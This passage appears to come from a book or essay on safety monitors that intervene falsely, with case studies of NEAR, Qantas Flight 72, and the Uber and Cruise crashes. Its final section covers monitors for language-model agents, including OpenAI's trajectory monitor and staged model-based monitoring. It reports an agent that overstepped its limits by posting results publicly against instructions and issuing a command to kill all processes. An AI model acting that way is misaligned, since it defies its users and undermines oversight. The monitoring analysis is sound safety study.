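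The first momentum dump began after almost 38 minutes. When it ended, the thrusters still had power for a few seconds. The software, still set to steer with them, fired them to turn back towards the Sun, which added momentum and triggered a second dump. The second dump exceeded a 300-second limit intended to catch runaway thrusters, so a protective rule handed control to a backup computer. The backup started with its default settings, which were to steer with the wheels.

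In simulations, the handover soon ended the problem, but the dumps continued on the real spacecraft. The rule switched computers five times, reached its limit on switching, and stopped restricting how long a dump could last. Eight more dumps followed over the next seven hours, the longest lasting more than 1,000 seconds. They probably used most of the 29 kg of fuel that NEAR lost. Because its panels often pointed away from the Sun, the spacecraft also ran so low on power that it switched off its data recorder, which erased the detailed record of what had happened.

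Controllers regained contact after 27 hours and carried out a make-up burn on 3 January 1999. That put NEAR on course to reach Eros on 14 February 2000, 13 months late, with enough fuel for its mission but little or no margin.

The wrong limit triggered an unnecessary intervention, but it probably would not have delayed the mission on its own. Hoffman and colleagues think that with the missing command in place, controllers could probably have recovered NEAR in time for one of the backup burns and entered orbit in January 1999 as planned. Because the response was faulty, the missed burn delayed the mission by a year.

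The investigators could not fully explain NEAR's response. They ran 128 simulations, which reproduced roughly the first 47 minutes but not the hours of repeated dumps. To reproduce the dumps, they had to add another fault, such as gyroscope noise 7 to 10 times higher than anyone had measured on NEAR. They also found 17 errors in the software and its settings, some of which could have prolonged the recovery, but the errors did not account for all the lost fuel.

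### What the review found about testing

Simulating an aborted burn would have exposed the missing command. The team ran the planned burn on a ground simulator with copies of all six flight processors, but never ran an aborted one. When investigators later simulated aborts with the same script, every run went wrong. The simulator was hard to use and often produced strange results, most of which were caused by its own faults, so the operators had little incentive to run extra cases. A second, software-only simulator could not have revealed the error because it did not reproduce the protective rules.

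Engineers had tested burn aborts and excessive thruster use before launch, but with earlier versions of the control software. Santo (2002) reports in *NEAR Spacecraft Flight System Performance* that the spacecraft went from design to launch in 29 months and that the team later uploaded software to add features. Each upload could make the old tests less relevant. Hoffman and colleagues recommend considering a full retest of the protective rules whenever the rules or the control software change.

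The script used in 1997 had contained the command, and nobody could establish when or why it disappeared. The operators had since adopted a new scripting tool and transferred some of the old scripts by hand, which might explain the loss, though the investigation did not confirm this. Version control was poor in other ways too. Two different programs were numbered 1.11, and a tool for reading the spacecraft's settings displayed some incorrectly.

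Hoffman and colleagues conclude that a wrong setting can do as much damage as a wrong line of code, and that settings need the same review, testing and version control as code. In the delivery drone's geofence, the map and the assumed braking rate of 5 m/s² would need the same treatment as the program that uses them.

This work costs money long after launch. The NEAR project had returned $3.6 million of its budget to NASA, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest NASA might have done better to spend it on reducing risk, for example on a better simulator and retesting the software.

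### Two spikes, 1.2 seconds apart

False sensor readings triggered the intervention on Qantas Flight 72, whereas the readings that triggered NEAR's abort were true. On 7 October 2008, the A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its nose suddenly dropped. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, the movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker drop followed less than three minutes later.

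Both drops came from functions that protect the aircraft when its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, is too high. Beyond a certain angle, the wing stalls and loses lift. One function pushes the nose down to prevent a stall, and another counteracts a tendency to pitch up at high speed. In the first drop, the first function moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that control pitch, by 4 degrees and the second moved them by 6. The pilots could not control pitch for about 1.8 seconds. These functions serve as monitors, although they are part of the flight-control software and not a separate module.

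The real angle of attack was about 2 degrees. One of the aircraft's three air-data units was intermittently reporting 50.6 degrees and marking the value as valid. The ATSB thinks the unit was probably labeling one measurement as another.

The flight computers had a filter for such errors. They compared the three units 25 times a second and normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of these differed too much from the median of all three, the computers kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If any unit did so for more than one second, they ignored it for the rest of the flight.

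At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted one new average without first comparing the units or limiting how far the value could jump. The manufacturer's simulation of the first drop shows what happened if a second spike was present at that moment:

| Time after the first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
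| 0 to 1.2 seconds | a spike shorter than 1 second | 2.3° | 2.3°, held in memory |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, from a second spike | 2.3° | about 26°, the average |
| After the second spike | about 2.3° | 2.3° | falls gradually to 2.3° |

Neither spike lasted a full second, so the computers did not reject unit 1. If the unit had failed completely and stayed at 50.6 degrees, they would have rejected it after one second, before the memory period ended, and the passengers would not have noticed anything.

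Airbus knew that spikes in angle of attack could occur on many flights, but in its experience any one flight had very few. An illustrative calculation shows why so few spikes seemed safe. Suppose each spike lasts 0.4 seconds. A second spike then defeats the filter only if it begins between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds after the first. If two spikes occur at random times in an hour, the chance of this is about 1 in 4,500. With 100 spikes there are 4,950 pairs, so on average about one pair will have that spacing. The filter, though good at handling occasional spikes, was therefore poor at handling a unit that kept producing them.

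### Why the other computers did not help

Each of the A330's three primary flight computers has two channels. One calculates the commands, and the other repeats the calculation and compares the results. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but they worked from the same specification, which contained the flaw. Given the same false spikes, both channels calculated a nose-down command.

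The computers did so at slightly different moments because they sampled the air data at different times. About two seconds after the first drop began, this disagreement caused the first computer to report a fault and give up control of the elevators. A second later, the third computer, which had taken over as master, also reported a fault. The second computer then took charge and commanded the second drop. The handovers worked as designed, but each one passed control to a computer with the same flaw. In Littlewood and Rushby's bound, this is the risk C, a fault common to both channels. Adding a fourth computer with the same specification would not have reduced it.

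The air-data units provided useful redundancy, since two of the three were correct throughout. For most measurements the computers used the median of the three units' values, and the median angle of attack would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees. Airbus treated angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 are both on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flies slightly sideways, they can both be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong even if the sensor on the left is correct.

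### How the designers missed the flaw

A test flight of the related A340 in December 1991 had revealed this problem when the computers rejected the left-hand unit although it was correct. The original filter came from the smaller A320 and had no memory period. Airbus redesigned it to correct this kind of false rejection, but the new version introduced the 1.2-second gap in its checks, which could let false data through.

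The safety assessment considered a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract. It classified this as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic", so the probability had to be below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Airbus set itself a stricter target of 10⁻⁹. The analysts identified only one way false data could cause such a command, two air-data units failing together, and calculated that this met the target. Their calculation may well have been correct for that scenario, but it did not account for any other way false data could cause the command.

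The ATSB knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours and judged the flaw to be within the limit for a hazardous failure. One event in 28 million hours is a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. But a single event is statistically compatible with true rates from about 10⁻⁹ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the record isn't enough to determine whether the design met either target.

The ATSB's criticism of the design process was fairly mild. It found many safeguards, including peer reviews, simulations and flight tests, but said the process "did not fully consider" the effects of frequent spikes. The air-data unit's manufacturer had not identified this type of failure in its analysis, and the unit's self-tests were not designed to detect it. None of the design manuals and checklists the ATSB sampled specifically mentioned repeated spikes. Airbus said that testing every combination of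 inputs to such a complex system was not practical. This seems fair for testing, but a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the data were still bad when the memory period ended.

Eight days after the accident, Airbus issued a procedure for crews to switch off a faulty unit. It had revised the procedure twice by early January 2009, the second time after another A330 had the same type of fault without a sudden drop. The permanent repair was new software. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new filter has no 1.2-second memory period and rejects a unit for the rest of the flight if its values oscillate. The ATSB was satisfied that this solved the problem. The cause of the spikes remains unknown, so the repair relies on the flight computers to detect bad data.

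### What carries over to learned systems

Engineers had specified the behaviour of both vehicles' control systems in ordinary code, with no learned components. The functions that the protections overrode were working properly, and improving them would not have prevented the false interventions, as Littlewood and Rushby's formula implies.

The A330's filter did the same job as the drone's input manager, which is part of the trusted base. If the input manager holds the last good position during a satellite glitch and then accepts a reading that is 80 metres off without checking it, a correctly proven geofence monitor may brake a drone that is nowhere near the hospital. Uploaded data, such as the drone's map, can also cause a false intervention. In August 1999, NEAR dropped into its lowest safe mode because the operators had not activated its new orbit data.

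Unlike the random false alarms in the earlier base-rate calculation, these two false interventions came from design errors, so the same inputs would produce them again. A single simulated abort was therefore enough to find NEAR's missing command. The A330's flaw appeared only with a particular sequence of spikes, which a tester would have had to think of first.

Normal operation gives little evidence about code that rarely runs. NEAR's main engine had fired only once before, and that burn did not need the abort script. The A330 fleet had flown for years, and its filter had probably dealt with many isolated spikes, but this was weak evidence about how it would handle repeated ones. Similarly, millions of uneventful kilometres do not test a self-driving car's response to a collision.

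### The accidents that protections prevent

Engineers installed these protections to prevent worse accidents, and there is some direct evidence that NEAR's did. Hoffman and colleagues found that the fault protection kept the battery from discharging completely before the spacecraft recovered, although it may also have prolonged the recovery. They also describe the loss of fuel on another spacecraft, Clementine, in 1994. Its processor wrongly held thrusters open for 11 minutes, and the software timers that should have closed them had an undetected bug. Clementine could no longer fly past its target asteroid. NEAR's designers therefore built the timers in hardware, so that one command could open a thruster for only 20 or 40 milliseconds. The investigators found no sign that a thruster had stuck open on NEAR in 1998.

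The evidence for the A330 is less direct. In a separate study of stall warnings, the ATSB identified 33 serious and higher-risk incidents, most of them on approach to landing. These incidents show that aircraft do get close to dangerous angles of attack, but they involved warnings, mostly brief, so they don't show how many stalls an automatic nose-down command would have prevented. Airbus pointed out that modern airliners with complex flight controls have a lower accident rate than earlier generations. That is true of the fleets as a whole, but newer aircraft also differ in many other ways.

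The designers had also limited the harm a false intervention could do. Below 500 feet, the stall protection acts only if the angle of attack stays too high for two seconds, and by then the computers would have rejected a single faulty unit. The pitch-up function works only at high speed with the landing gear and flaps retracted. In simulations just above 500 feet, a false command made the aircraft descend less than 100 feet, even if the pilots did nothing. The ATSB therefore considered a worse outcome than Flight 72's very unlikely.

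Nobody died on Flight 72, so the protections did more good than harm if they prevented even one fatal stall in those 28 million hours. They plausibly did, but the investigation did not count prevented stalls.

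## Two self-driving car accidents

False interventions are dangerous on roads, as they were on Qantas Flight 72. If a car brakes hard for no reason, the driver behind may not react in time. Uber's engineers tried to prevent such braking in the self-driving cars they tested. On 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two decisions that limited the car's emergency braking. Uber disabled the manufacturer's collision-avoidance system whenever its own software was driving, and it programmed that software to wait one second before braking hard.

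### Why Uber disabled the Volvo's emergency braking

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own lidar, radars, cameras and driving software. Volvo had equipped it with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could both respond to pedestrians. These worked when a human drove, but the car switched them off whenever Uber's software took over.

Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own signal, so a signal from another radar can look like an echo from an object that isn't there.

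The systems could also conflict over braking. Uber's software might plan to steer around a cyclist at a steady speed while Volvo's system called for full braking. The Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands, so the companies made sure that only one system was ever active.

The NTSB's preliminary report had given a less specific reason. According to KQED, it said that emergency braking was disabled while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

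### One second without braking

Uber's software could brake by itself, but when it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or required the deceleration to increase by more than 5 m/s² each second. During the one-second delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator in the driver's seat could take control. The software did not alert her when the delay began.

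If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within the same two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

Uber said it feared that false alarms would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in software still under development, but criticised Uber for combining it with the rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber's fear was plausible. Its records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of those 25 followed hard braking.

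### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
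| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
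| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | Suppression ends; the alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 mph | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Every time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from crosswalks.

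When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. To stop in that distance, it had to decelerate at about 8.4 m/s². The tyres could have provided about 9 m/s² on that road, but the software limited deceleration to 7 m/s². During the one-second suppression period, the car covered about 19 of the 22 metres.

Removing the suppression alone would have helped less than these figures suggest. By a rough calculation, with deceleration increasing at only 5 m/s³, the car would still have hit her at about 30 mph. At 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. These estimates ignore any brake delay and the few steps she might have taken in the extra time.

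The design therefore relied on the operator, effectively the only remaining monitor. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car. On this trip the operator was alone, and her phone was streaming a video. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

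The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also noted that people monitor an automated system less well when it rarely fails, so improving the driving software could make the operator a worse monitor.

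### What the factory system might have done

After the accident, Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded. It ran 20 versions, varying the woman's walking speed and angle. In the simulation, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before it, slightly earlier than Uber's software had recognised an emergency. The car avoided her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

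These results probably overstate how well the system would have worked. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, which excludes the radar interference that had led Uber to disable the system. It also assumed that the woman kept walking in a straight line at a constant speed. In the 17 successful versions, braking gave her time to walk clear of the car. Video shows her looking towards the real car about a second before the impact, and if she had stopped in surprise, some of those versions might have ended in a collision. The car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system was designed to respond to pedestrians.

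In independent tests, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a standard XC90 at the Tempe car's speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded from the simulations and tests that the factory system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe.

Even braking too late to prevent the collision would have helped in Tempe, because a pedestrian is far more likely to survive an impact at 10 mph than at 39 mph.

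### Making the two systems work together

When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove. Uber had moved its own radars to a different frequency and, with Volvo, added a rule for which system gets priority when both command emergency braking. The NTSB says only that the priority depends on the circumstances. That rule is now part of the trusted base, because a mistake in it could block a braking command the car needs.

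The technical obstacles took at most nine months to overcome. The NTSB found that Uber's earlier decision to disable the Volvo system without fully replacing its capabilities had removed a layer of protection and made testing riskier.

Uber also removed the one-second suppression, after first shortening it while testing the effects. The new software braked hard even when it could only make a crash less severe, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's simulation of the accident, it recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and braked in time to avoid her. The simulation shows that the changes addressed this accident, but not how the software would handle a different one.

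Uber said the changes did not increase needless hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph and 29 metres from 45 mph, the top speed in Tempe. At the higher speed, the software would have to assess hazards from more than three times as far away, which gives it more opportunities for error.

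### A robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

In Tempe, Uber had switched off a monitor because it interfered with the driving software. Five years later, a robotaxi in San Francisco made a similar accident much worse because its fallback responded as designed to a wrong diagnosis.

The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and nobody was in it. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the accident from two reports that Cruise commissioned: a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent and an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

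On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into a robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She suffered serious injuries.

Accounts differ on whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman points out that Exponent also found that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent listed the software's failure to anticipate that she might end up there as a contributing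 factor. Koopman is probably right that an automated driver should treat a collision in the next lane as a warning. Few human drivers could have braked within 0.78 seconds, but the dragging resulted from a separate decision, and Exponent accepted that an attentive human would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the software chose to pull over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains how the robotaxi's Collision Detection Subsystem determined whether the car should pull over or stay put after a collision. The response depended on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after another car scrapes the robotaxi's side, because a car stopped in traffic can be hit again. In this case, the subsystem classified a frontal collision with a pedestrian as a side impact and commanded the standard pull-over.

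The program located the impact from what the sensors had tracked just before it. At that moment the robotaxi's body hid most of the woman from its lidar. The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian was a big enough deal to fix the cars* quotes Exponent's finding that the lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. That probably explains why the program placed the impact at the side.

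Fox Business reports that the robotaxi also did not recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them.

A much simpler check ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, and the left front wheel began to spin at perhaps 20 mph, much faster than the car was moving. A diagnostic program detected the difference and put the car into a restricted mode, in which it slowed to a stop. Without this, Koopman writes, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet. The diagnostic didn't need to perceive the outside world, so it worked even though the rest of the software was no longer tracking her. But it was designed to detect problems with the car's motion, not a trapped person, and the car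 took another three seconds to stop after entering the restricted mode.

### Stopping safely is a decision

A fallback should leave a car in what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the SAE standard defines this as only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that the standard does not claim to cover safety. The definition doesn't require engineers to compare the risks of the available options, though the name suggests that they have.

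Unlike Auto GCAS, the fallback of a car that has just been in a collision has to choose whether to move. Let p be the probability that a person is under the car or touching it, H the harm done by moving in that case, and h the expected harm of staying where it is. Moving is better only if

p × H < h, or p < h/H.

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane while somebody checks, the car should pull over only when the chance that a person is trapped is below one in 10,000. That estimate would have to rely on a neural network interpreting camera and lidar data in the moments after a collision, when a person may be too close for the sensors to detect and in an unusual position. The fallback's trusted base therefore includes the perception software.

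Road driving produces too few collisions to show such a low error rate. By the rule used earlier for failure-free testing, showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 representative collisions handled without a mistake. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined 2,759 Cruise reports on pedestrian avoidance and behaviour after collisions, and found five collisions with pedestrians. Developers would therefore have to rely on simulations and staged tests with dummies, and show that these represent the ways real people fall.

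Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the robotaxi. The designers had made wrong assumptions about the sensors and the situations the car would meet, so they needed to validate the choice of manoeuvre as well as verify the code.

A car that waits for remote help depends less on its own perception. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the pull-over had already begun. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision the car wait briefly for remote assistance and not move until it has established where everybody is. Waiting blocks some traffic, which San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for, and the public pressure may have influenced the design. A rule that the car must always stay put after a collision would be easy to verify but would sometimes leave it on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine.

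### The remedy and the evidence for it

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It reached this estimate after reviewing past driving data and running simulations for about three weeks. The tenfold range suggests there was little evidence about such a rare event.

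Cruise updated the Collision Detection Subsystem and said that, with the new version, the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The recall filing doesn't explain how the update works or include test results. In the official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the field for the cause of the defect contains only "NR", for "not reported".

Passing the one known case is weak evidence, because a program that never pulls over would also pass it. A convincing test would vary the person's position, the direction of the impact and what the sensors could detect. It would also report how often the new software still pulls over when it shouldn't, and how often it stays in a dangerous place. Checking the result on the road would be impractical, since showing with 95% confidence that the accident recurs less than once per 10 million miles would take 30 million miles without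 a recurrence.

NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) repeats Cruise's statement about the update and does not describe any agency test of it. By then Cruise had stopped operating and none of its software was running on public roads, so the agency had little reason to check the update. The resume also records that the Cruise car had tried to avoid the person in all five pedestrian collisions.

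### What Cruise told the regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It said that Cruise, at a meeting the day after the accident, had failed to disclose the pull-over and the dragging. Quinn Emanuel concluded, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator, that Cruise had intended to disclose them by showing a complete video. In three meetings, including the one with the department, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

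More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise pointed out that it had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, but Koopman found that Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, so its conclusions about intent rest mainly on Cruise's documents and staff.

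The dragging was the most important evidence about the fallback, and it was left out. An account that ended with the first impact would have described a robotaxi that braked for a person another driver had knocked into its path.

### Needless braking as a safety defect

US safety agencies have also objected to cars braking too readily. In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating Cruise after three reports of its cars being rear-ended when they braked hard as another road user approached quickly from behind. Each car had a human safety driver on board.

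Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives several causes for the braking. The software could wrongly predict the path of somebody following closely, lose sensor precision because that person was so near, or react wrongly to something ahead. The driving software, not a separate monitor, caused the braking, but the danger is the same as that of a false intervention by a monitor. Cruise identified eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that might be related.

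Cruise disagreed that a recall was necessary. It had given NHTSA data that, it said, showed its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers. NHTSA asked for a recall anyway, and in August 2024 Cruise filed one covering 1,194 vehicles to close the investigation. A lower rate would be good evidence that the cars were safe overall, but the filing doesn't include the rates. Even a lower rate wouldn't excuse leaving a known fault in place once developers can correct it.

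The remedy was a set of software updates that Cruise had already installed. Cruise said the updates had "significantly reduced" the risk of unexpected braking, again without giving figures. They changed perception, prediction and planning, so they may have made the software better at telling real hazards from false ones. But making the software slower to brake would also have reduced needless stops, and the filing has no information on whether the cars still braked as early for real hazards.

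## Monitors added to language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by calling tools, for example to run commands, edit files or send messages. Like the software that drove the Cruise robotaxi, the model is a learned component that nobody can verify in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company came to add a monitor to one of its agents.

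OpenAI's staff had been using a model that could work on a single task for hours or days, and it sometimes overstepped the limits they had set. In one case it posted results to a public code repository, although its instructions were to post them only on Slack. Tests before deployment had not revealed such behaviour. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added the monitor. It then restored limited access.

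Many safeguards for agents judge one action at a time. OpenAI's monitor reviews everything the agent has done so far in the session (its trajectory), because a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome nobody would approve. If the monitor finds signs that the agent is bypassing a user's restriction or a security boundary, it can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the agent continue if the alarm was false.

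Pausing an agent is a much simpler fallback than an automatic pull-up or a route through traffic. But a pause doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. The person who decides whether to resume also wants the task finished, and may be too ready to dismiss an alarm.

To evaluate the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. One of the misses was a command to end every process the model was allowed to end on its machine. The command did no damage because it timed out before it ran.

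OpenAI did not publish the number of replays, the share of actions caught, the rate of false alarms or the computing cost. It calls the first version deliberately conservative and says it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. Nobody outside the company can check that claim without knowing the share of actions caught and the rate of false alarms.

### Checking tool calls against rules

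Some monitors for agents work more like the drone's geofence and compare each tool call with a formal condition. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) presents one built for a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations for an army. The monitor sits between the agent and the program that executes its tool calls. It applies each proposed call to a copy of the mission's records, checks the result against its rules, and lets the real call through only if the result passes.

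Some rules concern places, such as how close a landing zone may be to a threat, and others concern the meaning of text, such as whether a cargo list mentions ammunition. Four rules concern the order and timing of events:

- Sharing a casualty's record with a partner requires a recent release for that casualty and that partner.
- Launching an aircraft requires recent flight clearance and launch authority, and a recent casualty report if the case is urgent.
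- Deleting the last copy of a record requires a recent permission to do so.
- An aircraft that displays the protective medical marking may not carry non-medical cargo across the front line.

For the launch rule, "recent" means the last 360 minutes for the clearance and the authority, and the last 60 for an urgent casualty report. Here is how the monitor would apply it to a short trace:

| Time | Event | Monitor's response |
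|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Report of an urgent casualty, mission 7 | Stores the time |
| 09:10 | Flight clearance, mission 7 | Stores the time |
| 09:15 | Launch authority, mission 8 | Stores the time |
| 09:20 | Agent tries to launch mission 7 | Refuses, because mission 7 has no launch authority |
| 09:25 | Launch authority, mission 7 | Stores the time |
| 09:30 | Agent tries to launch mission 7 | Allows the launch |

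The agent's calls at 09:20 and 09:30 are identical, so a monitor that checked each call separately could not distinguish them. This monitor can because it stores three timestamps for each mission.

If the second attempt comes at 10:05, the casualty report is 65 minutes old and the monitor refuses the launch. The rule keeps an urgent patient on the ground because the evacuation is already late. The patient would be better served if the monitor raised an alarm as the hour ran out and still allowed a late launch. The study includes a missed deadline among its test violations and counts the refusal as a success.

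### What the rules prevented and what they cost

Kekatos and colleagues designed nine scenarios to break the rules. All nine violations occurred without the monitor, and none occurred with it. The monitor also allowed all nine legitimate scenarios. They also tested a monitor without memory, which missed six of the nine violations and refused calls in three of the legitimate scenarios. Memory therefore reduced both missed violations and wrongful refusals, which moving a threshold cannot do.

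The monitor made no errors in 400 randomised variants either, which puts the upper 95% limit on each error rate at about 2%. But these were variants of situations that the researchers had designed around their own rules, and they admit that this kind of test favours the monitor. The random scenarios did expose a bug in which two parts of the program looked up the same authorisation under different names, so the monitor refused all 33 legitimate attempts to open an authorised data feed. The hand-written scenarios had missed the bug because none granted the authorisation first.

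To measure how the monitor affected the mission, the team ran 400 simulated evacuations with a scripted planner that did not know the rules. Without the monitor, the planner delivered the casualty's record every time but broke a rule in 77% of runs. With the monitor, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85% of runs. In the other 60 runs, no permitted facility was within reach, so not delivering the record was the correct outcome. The monitor added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

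In a small test with a real language model, the monitor blocked an average of 4.6 calls per mission even when nobody was trying to mislead the model. Without the monitor, only one of 12 such missions had ended in a violation. The model could plan around the blocked calls, but most of them occurred in missions that would have caused no harm.

The checks are fast, averaging 5.2 microseconds per event on a desktop-class Apple processor, with 99% finishing within 13.3 microseconds. These times exclude network time and model inference (the computing a language model does to produce its output). The rules don't call a model, so the figures cover nearly all of the checking, but they leave out the main delay from a refusal, which is the time the agent takes to plan again. If one round of planning takes two seconds, it lasts almost 400,000 times as long as the average check.

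The figure is also low because the monitor judges what a text means by searching it for words from a fixed list. Kekatos and colleagues expect a real system to use a trained classifier, which would be slower and would bring back the problems of learned detectors for perception. To limit the effect of errors in judging meaning, they treat a match on the word list as only a "presumed" violation, which the monitor can refuse or pass to a human operator, depending on its settings.

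### Checking one monitor against another

The team also checked their monitor against MonPoly, an established program that evaluates formal conditions on recorded events. They translated the four timing rules into six formulas, because the launch rule needed three, and ran MonPoly on the records of the 18 evacuation scenarios, which contained 32 points in time. The two programs reported violations at the same six points.

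The agreement between the two programs is useful evidence that the team programmed its timing rules correctly, but it doesn't cover the other rules, and MonPoly ran on the records afterwards instead of guarding the agent. No scenario omitted clearance or launch authority, so the formulas for detecting those omissions never fired, and the programs would have agreed even if neither could detect them. A third set of scenarios, with launches that lacked each approval in turn, would have tested these formulas with little extra work.

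Agreement between the two engines also doesn't rule out an error in the rules they share. Both would block the late evacuation, just as both channels of the Qantas aircraft's flight computers calculated the same wrong command.

Running a second engine was still worth the effort, because preparing the records for a third program, DejaVu, exposed a mistake in how the team's export placed events in time. DejaVu reported five of the six violations, missing the late launch because its version of the rules could specify the order of events but not how many minutes passed between them.

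### A second model as the monitor

No short formula can express whether a long series of commands respects what a user wanted, so OpenAI has models judge the behaviour of other models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the system the company was using by August. Classifiers inspect the watched model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning where available, and the full sequence of events.

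OpenAI estimates that the system costs roughly 20% as much as the inference computing it monitors, though this varies widely between workloads. An agent that uses $1,000 of computing would need about another $200 for its monitor. The rule-based monitor's 5.2 microseconds are negligible by comparison.

The stages keep the cost down. Let c be the cost of the classifiers as a share of the watched model's computing, f the fraction of activity they pass on, and r the cost of investigating a piece of activity relative to producing it. Then

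overhead = c + f × r.

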